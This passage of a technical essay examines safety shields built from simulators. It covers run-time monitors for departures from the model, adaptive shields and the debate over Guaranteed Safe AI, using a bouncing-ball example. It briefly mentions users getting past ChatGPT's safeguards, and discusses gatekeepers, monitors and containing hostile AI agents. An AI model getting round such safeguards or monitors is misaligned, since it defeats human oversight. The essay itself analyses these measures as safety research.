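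No manufacturer can stage every dangerous situation on a real road, so regulators of automated driving accept simulated tests as evidence, but they also ask for evidence about the simulator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a separate part on "credibility assessment" for the virtual toolchain, the set of simulation tools that a manufacturer uses to validate an automated driving system. This part covers the components of the assessment and the documents that go with it. According to the regulation's introduction, authorities need criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. A UN regulation on systems that assist a human driver has its own annex on credibility assessment. Both regulations are on the legal database EUR-Lex.

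In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation calls for validated virtual test environments and continued monitoring of vehicles in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A related UN proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires track and real-world tests as well as virtual ones.

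The clearest procedure for checking a simulator against physical tests is the virtual testing protocol of Euro NCAP (2025), which rates the safety of new cars. A carmaker first documents its simulation and sensor models and compares simulated tests with physical ones. It then uses the simulation to predict how the car will perform. Euro NCAP picks some of the test cases at random, asks for their simulated data and repeats them physically. Because the choice is random, the carmaker can't tune the simulator to the cases that Euro NCAP will check.

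An independent tester could check a shield built from a simulator in a similar way, by drawing cells and permitted actions at random and seeing whether the plant ends each control period in a predicted successor cell. By the formula for the largest gap in $N$ trials, 59 trials without a miss would give 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of such trials end in a predicted cell. Raising the share to 99 per cent would take 299 trials, which could be run on a real ball and hammer in a few days at most. The tester should add trials near the edge of the safe set, where a miss is most likely to matter.

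The papers on shields contain little that an assessor could use, which is unsurprising because research prototypes need no approval. The paper by Harwani and colleagues comes closest to meeting an assessor's needs, because it marks each parameter of the board as measured, learned from data, assumed or chosen by design. An assessor could see at a glance that the lag in the braking model is an assumption, and would know what to measure first.

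## Can a shield detect that the plant has departed from its simulator?

An assessor can only test the plant in its current condition, and brakes wear and floors soften afterwards. A grid shield already measures the plant's state in every control period, so it can also compare each new state with the simulator's prediction.

The simplest monitor reuses the successor cells recorded for the safety game. After action $a$ in cell $C$, it raises an alarm if the plant's new cell is not among the recorded successors of $C$ under $a$. For the bouncing ball, with nine runs per cell and action, the record has up to 26 million entries. The compressed shield, with 2,972 regions, cannot replace this record because the shield stores only the permitted actions.

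Even without a monitor, a shield can reveal that the plant has departed from its simulator when it has no action left to allow, as sometimes happened to the driving shield in CARLA's pedestrian scenario. By then the guarantee had already stopped covering the car, and the car's next move depended on a default that the proof did not cover. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) counts the driving experiments as validation of shields in a realistic simulator.

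### False alarms and late alarms

An alarm can occur even when the model is right, because the successor state may be missing from the samples. If the samples miss 1 per cent of transitions, a ball that matches the simulator perfectly causes about a dozen false alarms in two minutes.

Bounces would cause many more false alarms. A ball that falls from 7 metres hits the floor at 11.72 m/s and leaves it at between 9.96 and 11.37 m/s, a range of about 70 cells. Nine random runs can record at most nine of those cells, so most normal bounces would raise an alarm. The 2023 shield simulated only the weakest bounce, which is good enough for the safety game, but a monitor using its record would raise an alarm at nearly every normal bounce.

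A better check simulates the last period again, starting from the measured state instead of the cell. For a bounce, the monitor runs the simulation with the lowest and highest factors and checks that the measured velocity lies between the two results, with an allowance for sensor error. This removes the sampling error, but someone must know which quantities are random and what their limits are.

Suppose this monitor watches a ball that falls from 7 metres, without being hit, onto a floor that sends it back up at only 0.80 times its impact speed. After 1.1 seconds the ball is 1.06 metres up and falling at 10.79 m/s, as predicted. It bounces just before the next measurement. At 1.2 seconds the simulator allows upward velocities from 9.91 to 11.31 m/s, but the real ball is rising at 9.32 m/s. The monitor measures a deviation of about 29 cells and raises an alarm.

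The alarm is correct but comes too late for any action to save the ball. The ball will rise to 4.48 metres and pass the 4-metre mark at 3.07 m/s. Even if the player hits it there as hard as the model allows, it comes back at only 1.93 m/s, and after a second such hit it peaks at about 3.7 metres, out of the hammer's reach.

On a floor with a factor of 0.84, the same monitor would measure a deviation of almost six cells at the first bounce. The ball crosses 4 metres at 4.29 m/s, above the 3.18 m/s it needs if all hits are on time, so a player could still save it. But the shield would have to switch to a stricter table, because the old one accepts balls that are too slow for this floor.

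An early alarm does not guarantee a remedy either. With an allowance of one cell, the monitor would detect a basketball's air resistance within 0.4 seconds of the drop, while the ball is still more than 6 metres up. A car could at least brake after such a warning, but the player can do little, because nobody can be sure of saving a basketball on the modelled floor.

### Checks derived from a proof

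Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, deal with both false and late alarms by deriving the monitor from a model they have already proved safe. They write the model in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their example is a water tank with level $x$ and maximum level $m$. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller chooses a flow $f$ between −1 and 1 litres per second, and the level then changes at rate $f$. The model allows only flows that cannot fill the tank before the next decision.

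For two successive measurements, the monitor checks that

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x_{\text{old}}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + f\,t, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon,$$

and that neither level is negative. Here $t$ is the time between the measurements. Mitsch and Platzer obtain these conditions from the logical statement that some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, reduces this statement to arithmetic in advance, so the computer in the machine only has to insert the measured values. No sampled successors are involved, and the check includes every transition that the model allows. On a real tank, the equation for the new level needs some slack, or the smallest ripple would raise an alarm.

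Monitoring the safety condition itself would be simpler, but the alarm would sound only after the tank had overflowed. Comparing the new level with the model can also be too late, as Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge. Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9.5 litres, the controller decides once a second, and the model permits an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. If the valve lets in 0.6 litres per second, the next measurement reveals the error, but by then 0.1 litres have overflowed.

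They therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before an action takes effect that the tank will still be safe at the end of the period, even if the plant deviates from the model by a stated amount. With a possible deviation of 0.1 litres per second, the monitor would reject an inflow of 0.5 and accept 0.4. If the check fails, a fail-safe controller takes over, for example by draining the tank. The monitor applies the same idea as inflating the successors in a safety game, but to one action at a time.

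The prediction monitor works only if the deviation stays within an assumed bound, which the method does not supply. Without that bound, Mitsch and Platzer promise only a "best-effort mitigation" after an alarm. Their method does not change the model. They advise the designers to revise it if alarms are frequent, and until then the plant depends on the fail-safe action.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine, which makes a coding mistake much less likely to undermine the proof. It also evaluated the controller and its monitors on commodity robotics hardware. The physical environment may still behave differently from the model, and the monitors check for this at run time.

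### Keeping several models at once

A designer who suspects that the model may be wrong can prepare several. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a finite set of models, each with a controller proved safe for it. The agent may take an action only if it is safe in every model still in the set. After each step, the method removes the models that are inconsistent with what happened, which gives the agent more freedom to act.

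For the ball, the set might contain floors with factors of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90. Before the first bounce, the player must act as if any of them could be real. If the ball rebounds at 0.87 times its impact speed, the other two are ruled out. In a second version of the method, the agent sometimes chooses a safe action because its result will eliminate a model. Fulton and Platzer prove that this version eventually leaves only the accurate model, provided that for each wrong model, every state has a safe action whose result would rule that model out.

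Nothing has to be recomputed when a model drops out of the set, so protection continues during an update. The main theorem guarantees that the system never reaches an unsafe state, provided the set contains the accurate model from the start and some action is safe in all remaining models.

If the real floor has a factor of 0.80, the first bounce contradicts all three models and the set is empty. The algorithm as printed then permits every action, because it only requires an action to be safe under every remaining model, and none remain. This is dangerous because the shield stops blocking actions just when all its models have been shown to be wrong. The theorem excludes this case, but an engineer who implements the algorithm should treat an empty set as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

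Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. The factor stayed constant within each of 1,000 training episodes but could change between them. The method had no safety violations, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204 crashes. They had translated the monitors into Python by hand. The experiment confirms the theorem but does not test its main assumption, because the true factor was always among the candidates.

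### Bounds that tighten with experience

A finite list of models is awkward when the unknown quantity can take any value in a range. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a single model safe for all values within bounds, then tighten those bounds while the system runs.

In one of their examples, a train must stop before a fixed point. The driver commands an acceleration $u$, but the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, with $\theta$ and $\varphi$ unknown. If full braking is $u=-B$, the shield can count on a deceleration of only $\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$, where $\underline\theta$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ an upper bound on $\varphi$. At speed $v$, it must therefore reserve a stopping distance of

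$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi)}.$$

With $v=20$ m/s, $B=1$ m/s², $\underline\theta=0.7$ and $\bar\varphi=0.1$, the worst-case stopping distance is 333 metres. If measurements raise $\underline\theta$ to 0.95 and lower $\bar\varphi$ to 0.02, it falls to 215 metres, so the train can brake later.

The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a total permitted failure probability, and every update uses part of it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and an update may fail with probability one in a million, a bound from one measurement needs a margin of 0.48 m/s². Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the margin to 0.048 m/s². The agent can decide when to update the bounds, but it must decide before seeing the measured values. Otherwise, it could pick the most favourable ones and make the bounds too optimistic.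 Once the total permitted probability has been used up, the bounds stay as they are.

Feng and colleagues state precisely what the real system must be like, under the name "compatible environment". Fixed values of the unknown quantities must exist for which two conditions hold:

- Every transition that the environment can make from a covered state under a permitted action is also a transition of the shield's plant model.
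- The measurements follow the stated equations and noise distributions.

The first condition is close to the simulation conformance that a grid shield needs. In a compatible environment, a run that starts in a covered state with valid bounds stays safe forever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the total budget.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks: two with trains, one with a robot that had to find a bridge in the dark, and one with aircraft avoiding each other. No shielded agent crashed in any of them, while unshielded agents averaged between 94 and 987 crashes during training over three runs. When a train had to learn to handle tracks with different slopes, agents with the adaptive shield earned an average return of 9.1 in each of two settings, compared with 5.8 for agents with a shield whose bounds never tightened. Unshielded agents earned 10.0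 and 9.5, so adapting recovered most of the return lost to the fixed shield's caution.

All of these environments were compatible by design. The shield learns which member of the family it is operating in, but it has no test for incompatibility, so it cannot detect that the plant lies outside the family.

The method also accepts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one, which is right for a constant parameter but dangerous when brakes wear. If $\theta$ drops to 0.8 after the shield has settled on 0.95, and $\varphi$ is 0.02, the train needs 256 metres to stop, 41 more than the shield reserves. New measurements would show weaker braking, but the shield would keep the old bound. Restarting with wide bounds before each journey would help, provided that the brakes did not change during the journey.

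As long as the bounds are valid, updating them causes no gap in protection. The shield uses the old bounds until new ones are ready, and the proof requires that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. A fallback, such as full braking, replaces any action the shield rejects.

### Repairing a broken assumption

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes a shield's assumptions when the environment violates them. GR(1) is a class of logical specifications that combine assumptions about the environment with guarantees that the system must keep as long as the assumptions hold. When a checker finds a violated assumption, the method pauses the agent, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions to fit what happened. If the guarantees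 are then impossible to meet, the program weakens them too. Finally, the method computes a new shield.

The first test was Minepump, a standard problem in which a controller must pump water out of a mine. The pump must run when the water is high but be off when methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two guarantees conflict, so the repaired specification requires pumping at high water only if there is no methane.

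The controller computed from the original specification met all its requirements in training but failed every evaluation in which the assumption could break. A learning agent with the adaptive shield succeeded in all of those evaluations and scored −765 on average, compared with −1,018 for a fixed controller computed from the repaired specification. An unshielded agent scored better, at −672, but never met the requirements.

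"Success" here means meeting the repaired guarantees, which are weaker than the original ones. A mine with high water and methane can now flood without violating the specification. Georgescu and colleagues also had to add an assumption that methane always eventually clears for two consecutive steps. No monitor can detect a violation of this assumption, because however long the methane has lasted, it might still clear later.

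The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the evaluation, oxygen fell twice as fast below a certain level. Shields that kept the old assumption failed, while the adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every evaluation. It did this by dropping the requirement to reach some of the divers' depths, which were no longer safe to reach.

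A game can be paused during a repair, but in a real mine the water keeps rising, so an engineer would have to choose a pump setting for the pause. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that when the checker detects a violation, the "formal guarantees may no longer hold". The new shield depends on the repaired assumptions, on sensors that report water and methane correctly, and on a description of the environment as a finite set of discrete states. A repair is based on the violation that has just occurred, and the next one may be different.

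### Relearning the probabilities

Some shields rebuild their model on a schedule instead of waiting for a violation. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a shield that updates its estimated probabilities continuously and records visits to states missing from its simplified model. At fixed intervals, it builds a new simplified model and computes a new shield. The old shield stays in use until then, even if the plant is already in a state missing from the old model.

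The Aalborg group has also moved in this direction with *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent learns, the method counts how often each transition occurs and estimates a range for its probability. By default it recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95, even with the worst probabilities in these ranges. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the safest action's.

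At first the ranges are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe, and the shield cannot distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones. Brorholt and colleagues found that the agent could then get stuck on the first acceptable route, and in two of five test environments it missed better ones. They therefore let the agent choose a completely random action on 5 per cent of steps, without consulting the shield. This leaves the plant unprotected on those steps during training, and a single bad action can be enough to cause an accident.

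Each experiment ran 100 times in small simulated environments. In one, called crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at every step. Without a shield, the final policy took the risky road and was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes. With the default shield, the policy took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes. But when the shield's lookahead was 75 steps instead of 100, the unsafe rate returned to 40.1 per cent, because each road is 100 steps long.

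In a second environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. The default shield reduced the unsafe share from 99.2 per cent to about 4 per cent, roughly the same as a shield computed from the true probabilities. However, the agent's reward was only 8.3 with the default shield, compared with 19.9 with the shield computed from the true probabilities.

More frequent updates did not always help. When the agent had to steer an aircraft past another one, 12.9 per cent of episodes ended unsafely with updates every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent with updates every 2,000. Near the gravity well, frequent updates did help, with 0.0 per cent of episodes ending unsafely at the shorter interval and 8.2 per cent at the longer one. In the aircraft task, cautious estimates sometimes led the shield to keep the agent on a mediocre route for which it had plenty of data,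 although a safer route might have existed among the states the agent had seldom visited.

These percentages are measurements. The method does not guarantee any limit on the total risk, because its shield keeps no record of risks already taken. Heck and colleagues point out this flaw.

The method also assumes that the list of possible transitions is complete and that the environment doesn't change. It assigns probabilities only to listed transitions, so if the plant makes an unlisted one, such as a slip in a direction nobody considered, the next shield will still leave it out. If the probabilities change, the estimates adjust, but slowly. Suppose the agent has tried an action 10,000 times and slipped 10 per cent of the time, and then wear raises the true rate to 30 per cent. After 1,000 more trials, a simple average of all the data would put the rate at 11.8 per cent.

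## What does this mean for guarantees based on world models?

A shield that relearns its transition probabilities from experience contains a small model of its world. Much larger models now help robots choose their movements, and some researchers want to base safety guarantees for advanced AI on models of the world. The term "world model" has two meanings in this work.

In machine learning, a world model is a network that has learned from recorded data to predict what follows an action, such as the next camera image or a compressed description of it. *Towards Safe World Models* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a survey of the safety of such models, distinguishes three uses. A machine can compare plans with the model, practise inside it, or use it to judge another controller. In formal verification, a world model is an explicit mathematical description of how actions change the world,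 to which a safety proof refers. The equations of the bouncing ball are a world model in this sense.

The sampling method could build a shield from either kind of simulator, since it needs only next states, but people can't check both kinds in the same way. Anyone who reads the ball's equations can see that they have no term for air resistance. A network trained on videos of bouncing balls has no such equations to inspect, and its predictions are reliable only if new balls behave like the filmed ones. The survey also contrasts a physics simulator's explicit assumptions about when it is valid with a learned simulator's assumptions about data and generalisation.

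### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes verifying AI systems against explicit world models. It argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

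The proposal has three parts. A world model describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows how far the system meets the specification in the world model. For the ball, the world model is the list of successor cells, and the specification excludes the dead states. The elimination algorithm and the induction in the proof of Theorem 1 together serve as the verifier.

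The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should overapproximate these effects, which means including everything that can happen even at the cost of including things that cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
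| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against human-made models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

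The ball's equations are probably at Level 3, since a physicist can audit them in a few minutes. Level 4 requires every real transition to have a counterpart in the model. The equations don't meet this requirement for a basketball because they omit drag. An inflated game would meet it if someone could derive a valid margin from physical laws.

On the verifier scale of 0 to 10, a proof that the probability of failure in the world model is zero reaches Level 9. Theorem 1 provides such a proof when the successors are exact. The ball example has an excellent verifier, a simple specification and a readable world model, but its guarantee still does not cover a basketball, and a stronger verifier would not change that.

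### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to contain errors and want the guarantee to reflect this. A designer can verify the system against several models, or against a probability distribution over models. To model people and other complex systems, they suggest nondeterminism. The model lists possible behaviours without giving their probabilities, and the proof must hold for each one. The adversary in the safety game is nondeterministic in this sense.

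They also give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The total-variation bound for shields had the same form. For the ball to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a day, or 864,000 decisions, $\varepsilon$ could be at most about one in 86 million.

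This formula suits errors that occur at random, such as gusts of wind, but a wrong parameter affects every step. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the floor is softer than the model assumes, and the model is otherwise right. The ball is then safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent, however long the game lasts. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives a lower bound of less than 8 per cent after 50 steps, which is valid but too low to be useful. For both kinds of error, the designer needs evidence from outside the model to estimate how likely the error is.

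One objection is that the world may be too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a planner only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong under every permitted action. For example, a player may know one reliable way to keep a ball bouncing without knowing the whole safe set. The planner's knowledge may also be inside a network that nobody can audit.

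Their other, more convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people see what they are. Calculating the effect of drag on the ball's shield was possible only because the model's equations were available to compare with the physics.

### The critics and the replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort analysing the threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds is not hostile to formal methods, and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that can also verify programs.

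The objection is strongest for the most serious threats. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a model would have to include its effects on the human body, and Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A complete theory of physics would not be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which researchers have to infer from data.

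The ball example supports the critics. The ball has only two state variables, and physicists have understood its motion for centuries. Yet an error of less than 3 per cent in one parameter can leave no safe state, and the finished shield shows no sign of the error. Anyone who expects a model of a body or an economy to tolerate larger errors needs a specific reason.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 can be right without predicting its exact value. Ammann suggests that one could show a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

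In a comment on the same post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes a simpler solution for DNA synthesis machines. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would then involve no biology, which makes the guarantee much easier to obtain, but the guarantee would depend on the board's judgement about every sequence on the list.

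Ammann is right in principle that a shield can protect a plant whose equations nobody knows, as long as its predicted sets are inflated enough. But inflating them may leave no safe action. The ball's safe set disappeared at a margin of about one cell. A car that can brake can tolerate a much larger margin, so Ammann's reply has to be tested in each domain.

Ammann accordingly limits the claim to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular people do. A commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates discuss well-understood closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together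 cover a lot, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. That is a reasonable case for the research, though the claim is narrower than guaranteed safety for advanced AI in general.

The two sides also disagree about run-time monitoring. Ammann wants a monitor to compare incoming data with the model and switch to a backup controller if they differ. The same commenter approves of monitoring but calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is too strong, because when a guarantee is conditional, a monitor can test whether the condition still holds.

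The alarm may come too late. On the soft floor, the first bounce revealed the error, but the ball was already lost. A backup also needs a safety argument that still holds when the main model fails. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in their self-driving car example by giving the backup system a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

Ammann also suggests verifying actions over short periods. In one design, an advanced controller stays in charge only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety, so the run-time check may need to cover only two steps. A shield similarly checks only one control period ahead, because its table of safe cells already accounts for the long term. Ammann's design also requires an advance proof that the simpler controller can recover from every state in which the advanced one is left in charge, and that proof needs a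 world model too.

### Where the ball is a poor guide

Everything so far about the ball also applies to guarantees based on world models, because a proof about a model holds for the plant only if the model covers the plant. Other parts of the comparison are too favourable to the world-model proposal.

The most obvious difference is human behaviour. A traffic model can let the car in front brake as hard as its tyres allow, and a shield can keep enough distance for that worst case, but nothing comparable limits what a person may do after reading a chatbot's answer. If the model allows every reaction, almost any answer could lead to a harmful one, and the safe set is empty. If it excludes some reactions, someone has to justify excluding them. Another commenter rightly asked Ammann how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

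People also adapt to the system, unlike the floor in the ball example. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. A safety assessment from the first year could then be wrong in the third, even if the car and the road had not changed.

In an open environment, even the list of state variables may be incomplete. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that call software tools as a case of the gap between simulation and reality. In tests cited in the paper, when users' requests changed from English to Chinese, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, and that of the Chinese model Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese values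 where the tool required English ones.

A designer who knows about this problem can add language to the model, just as one who knows about delay can add pending commands. Liu and colleagues recommend varying such conditions in tests, along with time-outs and incomplete replies from tools. But an agent on the internet can meet conditions that nobody has listed, and designers can't draw a random sample of all possible web pages because no grid of them exists.

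Specifications are also harder to write. The ball's specification consists of two inequalities. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, which would need both a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. Designers can specify a measurable substitute, but a system that optimises for the substitute may still cause the harm it was meant to prevent, even if a correct proof shows that the system meets the specification. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

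### ARIA moves towards software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser, and Ammann directs it. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA originally planned to show that powerful AI could work in safety-critical domains behind a "gatekeeper", a component that lets an output through only after verifying it. The updated programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that ARIA has moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also dropped a planned second call for projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include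 containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which made cybersecurity more urgent and disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. Neither cites a failure to model the physical world, so the change is not evidence that the critics were right. But because of it, the programme's main demonstrations will come from cybersecurity, where model error is usually smaller because a program's text determines most of what the program does. Physical systems, such as a ball bouncing off a floor, have no equivalent text.

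Work on physical applications continues. The projects from the first call will run to their planned end, including work on pharmaceutical supply chains for which the team interviewed more than 80 professionals. As the tools mature, Ammann hopes to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices. It is undecided whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

The thesis also explains why making proofs easier to produce would not settle the argument over world models. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Human experts will have to audit these carefully. Anyone who receives a proof from another organisation also needs a reason to believe that it applies to the system they have.

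### Safety filters on learned world models

Robotics researchers are already using learned world models to screen actions. An accurate network can still be unsafe, and the survey by Wang and colleagues gives several reasons. A network that has learned to predict rewards may discard details that matter only for safety. A network that generates video may produce convincing images with the wrong physics. Few viewers would notice if a video showed a ball with a bounce factor of 0.85 instead of the real 0.82, but at 0.82 no player can be sure of saving the ball.

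Optimisation makes model errors worse, because a planner tends to pick actions whose results the model predicts too favourably. Similarly, the agent in the ball example is penalised for every hit, so it benefits from waiting as long as the shield allows. This keeps the ball near the edge of the safe set, where a small model error does the most damage.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) respond by not letting the learned model decide which movements are safe. Their world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts a compressed description of the future instead of images. Other programs propose up to 16 short sequences of movements. The network estimates each sequence's progress and collision risk and ranks the sequences. A separate shield with no learned parameters then removes every sequence that fails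 any of eight checks, such as joint limits and stopping distance. The robot starts the highest-ranked remaining sequence, or stops if none remains.

Zhong and colleagues describe their guarantees as "conditional, and narrow". They prove that the chosen sequence passes the shield's checks whatever the network predicts. Passing those checks keeps the robot safe only if the shield's model of the robot is conservative and its map of free space is correct. They say the guarantee does not cover a transparent obstacle or a heavier load, and they attribute no guarantee to the learned model.

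They tested the system on simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 episodes for each version:

| Version | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No shield or ranking | 54% | 18% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% |
| Shield and random choice | 31% | 7% |

The shield prevented many collisions. But about 18 of the 600 episodes with the full system still had a collision, so passing all eight checks did not ensure safety even in the simulator. The robot had more than twice as many collisions when it chose at random among the sequences the same shield permitted. If the shield had blocked every dangerous sequence, how the robot chose would not have affected the number of collisions. The learned ranking therefore seems to affect safety in practice, although it plays no part in the proof. Zhong and colleagues did not test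 a real robot.

One set of figures in the paper is hard to reconcile with its method. The network reportedly missed 14 per cent of collisions and random guessing missed 88 per cent, although the warning threshold for each caught 90 per cent of collisions on separate validation data. Both should miss about 10 per cent on similar test data.

### Conformal calibration

A predicted collision risk is useful for setting a threshold only if it matches how often collisions happen. For example, among movements with a predicted risk of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent should end in a collision. Zhong and colleagues trained the network for this property, called calibration, and the average discrepancy between predicted and observed rates fell from 14 to 4 percentage points. They then used conformal calibration, a method that sets a threshold with a known error rate without assuming any particular probability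 distribution.

Suppose a designer has the network's risk scores for 99 movements that ended in a collision, and is willing to miss 10 per cent of collisions. The designer sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. The filter will miss the next dangerous movement only if its score is below the threshold, which would put it among the ten lowest of 100 scores. If the new movement is equally likely to have any rank, the probability of a miss is 10 per cent. This holds even if the network is poor, although a poor network will also reject many harmless movements.

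The condition about ranks, called exchangeability, means that the old and new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. The coverage guarantees for measured gaps between simulator and plant rest on the same kind of argument and share its weakness. A new building, different lighting or a change to the robot can make the new cases systematically different from the old ones. Zhong and colleagues write that deployment "routinely violates" exchangeability.

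The selection of movements can break it too, even in the same building. Suppose that all 16 proposed sequences are dangerous and that the filter misses each with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that it misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81.$$

A robot that relied on this filter alone would then carry out one of the missed sequences, because no others remain. The threshold is right for a dangerous sequence drawn at random, which is not how the robot chooses. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since one hidden obstacle can cause the network to miss all 16 sequences at once. That would lower the chance that at least one gets through, but when one did, others would be more likely to get through too. To find the real failure rate, the designer would have to calibrate on the sequences that the complete system selects, and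 recalibrate whenever the system that proposes them changes.
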